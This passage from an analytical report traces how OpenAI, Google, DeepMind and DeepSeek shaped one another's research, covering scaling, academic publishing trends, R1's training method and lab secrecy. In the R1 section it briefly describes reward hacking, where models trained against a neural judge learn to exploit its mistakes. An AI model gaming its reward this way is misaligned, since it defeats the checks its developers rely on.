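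For most groups trying to build similar models, the main obstacle was compute, and the second was finding engineers who could train a model across hundreds of chips. Data and ideas were much less of a problem. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 with chips that a cloud company lent it for free, and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. Rethink Priorities found no university, very small company or government laboratory that had built a comparable model alone.

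DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but they moved more slowly than they could have because they hadn't fully appreciated how useful it would be or how predictably it would improve with size. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He said that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 later added "an organizational push". OpenAI therefore influenced Gopher through a former employee as well as through its results.

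Former Google engineer Iulia Turc thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. She said Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent earlier, but she was unsure whether it would have made this a priority. This fits the table, where Google took 11 months longer than DeepMind despite having at least as much hardware.

Publicity seems to have sped up the followers more than anything else did. The paper attracted little public attention. Online searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, then reached the peak within two weeks, as people with early access posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. The few specialists who read the paper closely already had the evidence, but a demonstration that executives and investors could understand probably led them to approve large budgets.

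OpenAI persuaded its rivals to scale up their models, but for almost two years they also copied its inefficient rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this 2020 rule had made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. With a better balance, a lab could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and a third of the compute. By then, Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with 530 billion parameters, and Google had trained one with 540 billion.

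Cottier guessed that without the two OpenAI papers, another lab would have taken six months to either discover the scaling laws or build a model like GPT-3, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Six months is a modest head start for a result that so many others imitated, though the range is wide because outsiders knew little about DeepMind's and Google's plans.

### How ChatGPT changed Google

Google had a model better than GPT-3 almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then it had also built a conversational model, LaMDA, but hadn't opened it to the general public. ChatGPT was therefore more a commercial threat to Google than a scientific one. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because it feared for its search business.

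Google then merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. The two labs had been training separate large language models and competing for the company's chips. The combined division, led by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, concentrated on one family of models, Gemini, and released the first of them that December. Gemini's researchers came from both labs, and its technical leaders included Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, who had announced DeepMind's StarCraft project in 2016. DeepMind was now moving researchers to chatbots from games, an area where OpenAI had once followed its work.

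ChatGPT almost certainly explains why Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind when it did, after keeping them separate for nine years. But Google would probably have merged them eventually, because training costs were rising quickly and running two expensive programmes would have become harder to justify every year.

ChatGPT affected Google's priorities for years, and the effort to match it may have left Google badly placed for later advances. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals pulled ahead in coding and in agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. This is one anonymous account, but two of the engineer's colleagues also blamed delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on a failure to prioritise coding, and Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in that area. In August 2026 it moved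 Hassabis to the role of chairman and put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive.

Pressure also ran the other way. Google's Gemini 3 did well enough in late 2025 that OpenAI declared a code red of its own.

### What university researchers did

Most academics could not train a model like GPT-3, so they had to respond differently. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. About seven in ten worked in universities and the rest in industry. The interviews, each about an hour long, took place between November 2022 and May 2023.

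The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an influential paper, many researchers apply its method to one task after another, because the results come easily and someone else may publish first. When the easy results run out, more of them study the method's flaws or look for something new. One interviewee compared the rush after BERT with the one after AlexNet. Several thought the latest easy phase was work on prompting, which means writing instructions for models such as ChatGPT. The interviewees disagreed about scaling. Some considered it simple for anyone with enough chips, while a minority called it real exploration because larger models kept doing unexpected things.

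These interviews are good evidence of the reasons researchers follow a successful method, including pressure to publish and reviewers who favour familiar work. They can't show how many people OpenAI redirected. Some participants were recommended by others, so the sample isn't representative. ChatGPT also came out just as the interviews began and was widely discussed at the time.

In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), Xia, Zhu and colleagues examined 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences. They used a small language model to identify which were about large language models (LLMs), based on their titles and abstracts.

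| Year | Papers about LLMs | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | |
| 2020 | 1,105 | +120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | +44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | +27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | +90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | +84% |

Growth in the number of papers slowed for two years after GPT-3, then jumped after ChatGPT. If growth had stayed at the 2022 rate, there would have been about 3,300 papers in 2024, less than half the actual number. GPT-3 seems to have redirected companies much more than academics, perhaps because OpenAI kept the weights private and at first restricted who could use the model.

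ChatGPT was not the only cause of the jump. Meta released the weights of its Llama models in 2023, which universities could then run and modify themselves. Xia and colleagues count work on BERT and Llama along with work on OpenAI's models, so their totals don't separate one lab's influence from another's. The total number of conference papers was also growing. Still, such a sharp acceleration, right after growth had been slowing, is the best statistical sign that ChatGPT affected academic research.

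Researchers also changed where they published. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) compared the papers that 4,181 established NLP researchers published in 2015–2020 with those they published in 2021–2026. The share of papers that the average researcher published at general machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, rose by 8.6 percentage points. The share in the main programmes of NLP conferences fell by 19.2 points, but most of that share moved to a new, less selective track at the same conferences.

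Newcomers also shifted toward general machine learning conferences. Among researchers who entered the field in 2019, 84% published most of their first three NLP papers at NLP conferences, and 5% favoured general machine learning conferences. Among those who entered in 2024, the shares were 74% and 21%.

To find out whether researchers had changed their topics or only their conferences, Jurgens then held the mix of topics fixed and measured how much of the shift remained. With broad topic categories, 58% of the gain at machine learning conferences came from researchers submitting the same kind of work to a different conference. With finer categories, however, researchers who switched conferences had changed topics more than those who stayed.

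This migration is difficult to connect to OpenAI specifically. GPT-3 appeared at NeurIPS, and so did some of the most influential follow-up work from Google and DeepMind. Papers at machine learning conferences also receive more citations than similar papers at NLP conferences, which gives researchers a reason to move regardless of what OpenAI does. Jurgens chose 2020 as the dividing line because of the first large language models, but the shift remains significant with any dividing year from 2017 to 2022. The general machine learning conferences had been gaining share since 2015, although the NLP conferences began to decline only after 2020.

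### Had Google already turned the field?

OpenAI built GPT-3 on the transformer, a Google design, and Google's BERT had already made pretraining the normal approach in NLP. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) attributes the "gold rush" of ever larger language models to BERT's success in 2018. On this view, Google started the competition to build larger models and OpenAI won it. Google's T5 had reached 11 billion parameters before GPT-3 appeared.

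In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024), Zhu and Rzeszotarski searched 7,650 papers from ten major NLP conferences between 2020 and 2023 for mentions of language models in general and of 103 specific models. At the first conference, in July 2020, 35% of papers mentioned language models. Those papers had been submitted before GPT-3 came out, so GPT-3 can't have been the reason for the mentions. The share then rose by about five points per conference until it reached 84% in December 2023. The trend didn't change suddenly after GPT-3, and there was only a hint of a sudden change after ChatGPT, when the share rose ten points in half a year.

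The models themselves changed much more abruptly. The figures below are shares of all mentions of specific models at one of these conferences, EMNLP.

| Model family | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and models derived from it | 55% | 25% |
| GPT and models derived from it | 5% | 30% |
| Recurrent networks, an older design | 20% | 2% |

The share of BERT and related models fell from 56% to 19% in papers that discussed language models most, but stayed above 40% in papers that mentioned them only in passing. Researchers who focused on language models switched to OpenAI's models and their competitors, while many who just needed a tool kept using BERT.

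The rival explanation is therefore right about the first shift. NLP researchers were adopting pretrained language models because of Google, and would have continued without OpenAI. But it doesn't explain why they moved from adapting a modest model for each task to prompting one very large model for everything. Google had published the necessary techniques and had the hardware to combine them, yet it followed OpenAI by 18 months. OpenAI can also claim some credit for the first shift, since the first GPT came out four months before BERT.

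OpenAI probably had a greater effect outside NLP. Software engineering and robotics researchers had paid little attention to BERT, but a system that could write code or follow instructions was far more relevant to them. By 2024, around 10% of papers at many software engineering and computer systems conferences were about LLMs, and the share was higher at several human-computer interaction conferences.

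### Did research become narrower?

Joel Klinger and co-authors argued in a 2020 paper that AI research was concentrating on a few tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. The trend they described started before GPT-3 could have had much influence, so OpenAI at most strengthened it.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studied about 9,250 papers with public code and found that teams mixing academics with company researchers tended to adopt the companies' questions and practices. These teams were also more successful, which gives other academics a reason to imitate them. But purely academic teams still produced most of the literature, and they worked quite differently.

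Some of the researchers who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues worried about a "monoculture". One said that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons everything else. Another described linguists leaving NLP because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.

Researchers' choice of models was narrowest when BERT dominated, before ChatGPT existed. In most years, about 80% of papers mentioned one model family more than all the others combined, and at BERT's peak, BERT was that family in 61% of papers. Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that the share of papers with any such dominant family had fallen to 70% by the end of 2023. GPT had become more popular, but so had T5 and Llama.

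Language models have widened the range of questions researchers study. They brought new topics to other fields, including automated software repair and robots that follow spoken instructions, and gave NLP researchers new problems such as false statements by chatbots. But most of this work uses the same underlying method, the transformer. Klinger's concern about methods is consistent with this growth, because applying the transformer to new problems does little to test whether another method would work better.

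The more serious harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the alternatives that researchers never tried. Neural networks were once a neglected alternative. Some interviewees recalled that work on them languished until 2011, partly because funders wanted methods that scored well immediately.

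## What did DeepSeek's arrival change?

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training models to reason at length. OpenAI had shown four months earlier that such training worked, but had kept the details private. Researchers quickly built on DeepSeek's method, and more labs, including OpenAI, began to release open weights. Several other groups were close to the same method, so DeepSeek probably made it public only a few months sooner than they would have. DeepSeek had more influence on the spread of open weights.

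### A hedge fund's lab

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and paid its costs. Liang Wenfeng ran both companies. The fund already owned about 10,000 Nvidia chips, which it had bought for its own research before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek therefore started with money and compute, and had no outside investors waiting for a product.

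Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates and young researchers from Chinese universities. Few came from the leading American labs, so DeepSeek can't have affected those labs much by hiring away their researchers. Its influence came from its results and from what it published, which makes that influence easier to interpret than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### The $5.6 million model

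DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a mixture-of-experts model it released in December 2024. Parts of such a model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Other labs had already built mixture-of-experts models, including Mistral in late 2023. DeepSeek used smaller and more numerous experts, did much of the arithmetic at low precision, and kept its chips calculating while they exchanged data.

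The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is believable, because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3's size and data and predicted 2.5 million hours. V3 was cheap to train because it used few parameters per token, and it followed the same scaling laws as other models.

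But the figure covers only the final training, not earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek noted in its report. It also assumes that chips are rented at $2 an hour, while a lab that trains models all year needs a large stock of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips.

People also compared the figure with the wrong model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compared V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had come out 21 months before V3, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability had fallen throughout that time. A better comparison is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched on benchmarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had an interest in playing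 down a rival, but if he was right, DeepSeek spent perhaps a fifth as much, at least six months later. That is a substantial saving, but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

DeepSeek's models were also cheap to use. A January 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Part of that gap was presumably OpenAI's profit margin, but DeepSeek doesn't seem to be selling below cost. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, cite estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin on running models is as high as 90%.

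### What OpenAI had shown

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning and said that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think.

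OpenAI didn't publish o1's training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its lead. Rivals now knew that the approach worked but had to guess at the details. Some suspected that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained another model to grade each step.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's method was simpler than those guesses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from the pretrained version of V3 and using no worked examples of reasoning.

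For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then compared each mathematical result with the known answer, or ran the model's code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning itself. The team avoided a neural network as the judge because models trained at length against such a judge learn to exploit its mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

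The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared the 16 answers with one another. It gave each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the others. If 12 of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would get only +0.58, so the model learns more from a correct answer when correct answers are rare. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, the model would learn nothing from the question.

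GRPO limits the size of each update, as OpenAI's PPO does, and penalises the model for drifting far from a recent version of itself. PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the first, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. DeepSeek had already published the algorithm in February 2024.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back and check its own work without being explicitly taught to. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

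To make a more usable model, DeepSeek started again from V3 and trained R1 in four stages:

1. The team trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and mixed them with material on writing and other tasks. This gave about 800,000 examples for further training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
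4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Neural networks judged these qualities, so the team used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow general instructions, its win rate was 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. Training with checkable rewards had produced nearly all of the mathematical ability, and the other stages made the model pleasant to use. DeepSeek later reported that this work cost $294,000 in compute, on top of the cost of V3.

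DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and released those too. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after this training, while a Qwen model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%. A group with little compute therefore did better to train on a strong model's answers than to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

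### Who built on R1

Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced R1-Zero's self-checking in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 of compute. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, with its code and data. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO scored 50% on the AIME, slightly above DeepSeek's result for that size, in half as many training steps.

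Other researchers worked on R1's weaknesses. The DeepSeek team had reported that R1 sometimes thought for too long about simple questions. In June 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cited seven papers on shortening such reasoning or controlling its length. One of the methods, O1-Pruner, is named after OpenAI's o1, which had started the interest in reasoning models. Unlike o1, R1 let outsiders read the whole chain of reasoning and retrain the model.

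Some of the follow-up work needed the weights, not just a description of the method. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) merged the parameters of R1 and V3, without further training, into a model that reasoned about as well as R1 with around 40% less output. Nvidia has also relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron family, according to Brand and Lambert.

Without DeepSeek, researchers would probably still have had a public recipe for training reasoning models by the middle of 2025. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, had published reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in November 2024, on a smaller scale. Alibaba released the weights of an early reasoning model the same month. On the day R1 came out, the Chinese lab Moonshot described a similar method for its model Kimi k1.5 but kept the weights private. R1 probably got most of the attention because it was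 much stronger than earlier open models and its paper was clear enough to follow.

### Did the training add new ability?

Researchers soon disputed what this kind of training does. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts will usually fail on the first try, but has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Training might only make such occasional successes reliable.

In April 2025, Yang Yue and co-authors, mostly at Tsinghua University, compared models before and after training with checkable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given a large number of attempts. This suggests that the training made models better at finding answers they could already reach, and even narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, by contrast, enabled models to solve problems that the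 original model couldn't.

A team led by the University of Washington then found that a Qwen mathematics model improved by 21 percentage points on a standard test when trained with random rewards, and by 29 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many of the papers that followed R1 used Qwen, so some of their reported gains may come more from Qwen's pretraining than from the new methods.

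Nvidia researchers got a different result by training for much longer. Their model solved some problems that the original model got wrong on every attempt. Differences in training length may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

DeepSeek's own account fits the view that pretraining matters a great deal. The team wrote that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that V3's data contained a lot of mathematics and code. The data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though the team says this was not deliberate. The dispute matters little to most users, who want a correct answer on the first attempt.

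### More labs release their weights

Baidu changed course most clearly. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better. In February 2025, weeks after R1's release, Baidu said it would release the weights of its next main model, and it did so that June. Moonshot, which had not released the weights of Kimi k1.5 when it introduced the model in January, released those of Kimi K2 in July.

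DeepSeek's success surely encouraged other Chinese labs to release their models' weights, but they had other reasons too. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explained that releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own hardware. A lab with too few chips would have this reason even if DeepSeek had never existed. Alibaba had been releasing weights since 2023, so it wasn't following DeepSeek.

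Not every lab became more open after DeepSeek's arrival. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through each company's own service. Meta's earlier Llama models had done more than any others to popularise open weights.

OpenAI's response is easier to connect to DeepSeek because Sam Altman made the connection himself. Eleven days after R1 came out, he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. Altman told CNBC that month that the prospect of a world built mostly on Chinese open models had been one of the factors in the decision.

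DeepSeek probably did cause OpenAI to release the open gpt-oss models in 2025, but they were much weaker than OpenAI's frontier models, which stayed private. Epoch AI scores the larger gpt-oss model at 140.8 on an index that combines many benchmarks, about level with the 142.2 of DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss, scores 150.0.

### How investors reacted

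On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce chip sales. V3's training cost had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week, but DeepSeek's chatbot had only reached the top of Apple's US app chart the weekend before. As with GPT-3, publicity seems to have influenced investors more than the technical paper did.

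The biggest cloud companies quadrupled their capital spending between GPT-4's release and mid-2026, in line with earlier projections, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These companies are the largest buyers of AI chips, and they did not behave as if DeepSeek had invalidated prevailing cost assumptions overnight, as Baciak and colleagues write that it did.

One bad day for Nvidia is too little evidence of how investors usually respond to open models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 with open weights and 24 closed. An earlier study had found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major releases, most of them closed. Björkegren tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. He separated the effects of releases that came close together and adjusted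 for the general trend in yields.

Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed model releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The gap between the two held up in most checks, but the rise around open releases was only borderline significant by itself. When all the releases were pooled, the effects roughly cancelled out.

It's unclear why yields would move in opposite directions. Open models may allow many more companies to invest in AI, which would increase the demand for borrowing. The result depends on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bonds, and it's based on only 47 events. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, so his finding is more about open weights in general than about DeepSeek. He also found no reliable effect of open releases on American technology shares, so Nvidia's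 fall looks like an exception.

### Where open models stand in late 2026

The best open models are still months behind the best closed ones. Analysts usually measure the lag by how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. Epoch AI has done this for several kinds of ability, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a similar estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

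| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

When the best models are improving fast, a model only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In June 2026, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while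 leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

The gap between open and closed models also changes with each new method. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model from three periods: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. In each period a closed lab jumped ahead, and open models took about half as long to catch up with its first model as they had in the period before. They also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while newer open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue. That is too dismissive of R1, whose main users were other researchers, but it's a fair warning against judging a model's commercial importance by its publicity.

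By October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, according to 박 (2026) in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

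DeepSeek is no longer the clear leader among open labs, but one of several strong ones. On 20 October the top open model on Artificial Analysis's ranking came from the phone maker Xiaomi, and a Moonshot model passed it within a week. DeepSeek came second on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity test, and its prices are still unusually low. Its V4 Flash model cost about 90% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in July 2026, while the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper (Tunguz, 2026).

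DeepSeek also still publishes tools that rivals can use. On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. Brand and Lambert expect other companies to adopt it quickly, which would make DeepSeek's models cheaper to run everywhere. A DeepSeek engineer said the lab was competing against time, not other developers, and hoped the release would bring artificial general intelligence sooner, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*.

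Governments may limit how far this goes. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology. In October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert point out that it's unclear whether the order also covers American models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

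## Do new labs make AI research more open or more secret?

New labs usually make AI research more open at first and more secret later. A new lab has reasons to publish, because it needs researchers and a reputation and doesn't yet have a product to protect. Established labs that compete for the same people then have to let their own staff publish too. Once the research is worth money, competition gives every lab a reason to keep its results private. OpenAI went through both stages, and its success with ChatGPT led Google to restrict what its researchers could publish.

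### Publishing to recruit

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The patent promise was unusual, but publishing papers was already normal. *Fortune* noted on launch day that researchers with commercial ties often shared their work in papers, although business interests guided what they studied. DeepMind had described its Atari system in the journal *Nature* earlier that year.

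OpenAI's founders saw openness partly as a way to hire. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not make it safe and might make it more dangerous. Sutskever largely agreed, writing that if AI improved very suddenly, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, which didn't require sharing the science.

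OpenAI's founders planned for exceptions to openness from the start. In November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI's leaders therefore already expected to become more secretive, years before they had anything to sell.

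Competition for researchers can make a secretive company more open, as Apple shows. In early 2016 Brockman doubted that anyone good was accepting Apple's high salary offers. Apple didn't let its AI staff publish, and 9to5Mac reported that this put off the best people, who feared dropping out of the scientific community. Researchers also thought the ban had contributed to Apple's voice assistant, Siri, falling behind Google's and Amazon's, because its engineers couldn't draw on advances in the field.

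That December, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, told the NIPS conference that the policy had changed. One of his slides read "Can we publish? Yes", according to Slashdot's *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning* (2016). SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that he aimed to attract and keep researchers. Apple's first AI paper came out later that month. Its researchers had submitted it on 15 November, according to Reisinger's *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (2016), so Apple had presumably decided to publish some weeks before the speech.

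OpenAI can't take much credit for Apple letting its researchers publish. Business Insider pointed out that Google and Facebook already let their staff publish, and both employed far more researchers than OpenAI did. Apple was the last big company to give in to a norm older than OpenAI, and it would probably have done so at about the same time without OpenAI.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper on how it had built the model, but released only the smallest of four versions, saying people might use the largest to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

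OpenAI's delay in releasing the largest version of GPT-2 had little practical effect. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The next month Salesforce released a slightly larger language model in full, so OpenAI's caution had not become standard practice in the field.

With GPT-3, OpenAI again published the method, but it kept the weights private and sold access to the model. It explained in June 2020 that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders had the hardware to run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the model.

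With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing its method as well. It left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani cited OpenAI as an example of how the industry was becoming less transparent.

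OpenAI did publish a long account of GPT-4's risks, including outside testers' findings. A lab can be open about some things and closed about others, as the table shows for five models at release.

| Model | Method | Weights | Training data | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Published | Smallest version only | Described but not released | Discussion of possible misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Published | Private | Described but not released | A section on misuse and bias |
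| GPT-4, 2023 | Withheld | Private | Withheld | A long report on risks |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Published | Released | Partly described | Very little |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Mostly withheld | Private | Mostly withheld | None until three weeks later |

Published methods help rival labs most, because those labs have the chips to use them. Released weights help universities and small companies that couldn't train the models themselves. Safety findings help governments and customers and give away relatively little to competitors, so commercial rivalry is a weak excuse for withholding them.

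### Google restricts its papers

Google began to restrict what it published about its AI research three months after ChatGPT came out. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, had told staff that February to hold back their work. Dean said Google would share papers only after it had turned the results into products, because OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Google had published the size and design of its PaLM model in April 2022, but it left both out of its May 2023 report on PaLM 2.

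DeepMind also tightened its publication rules, according to seven current and former research scientists who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points of that report. Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers about generative AI and often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer papers today.

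Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. But a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab did not block papers about security vulnerabilities.

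According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. That is compatible with what the scientists described. DeepMind still publishes a great deal, and the embargo covers only work it considers strategic, though this is the work rival labs would most like to read.

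A six-month embargo is a substantial delay in this field, where DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by only four months. A competitor may well have found the same thing independently by the time the embargo ends. If so, the embargo makes other researchers duplicate some work but doesn't keep the idea from them for long.

Google was also slow to publish safety findings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limits and risk assessments. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google said it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The six-page card came out three weeks after the model. In a letter that August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune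 (2025). They also complained that the card had no substantive detail on external testing, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

### Counting papers

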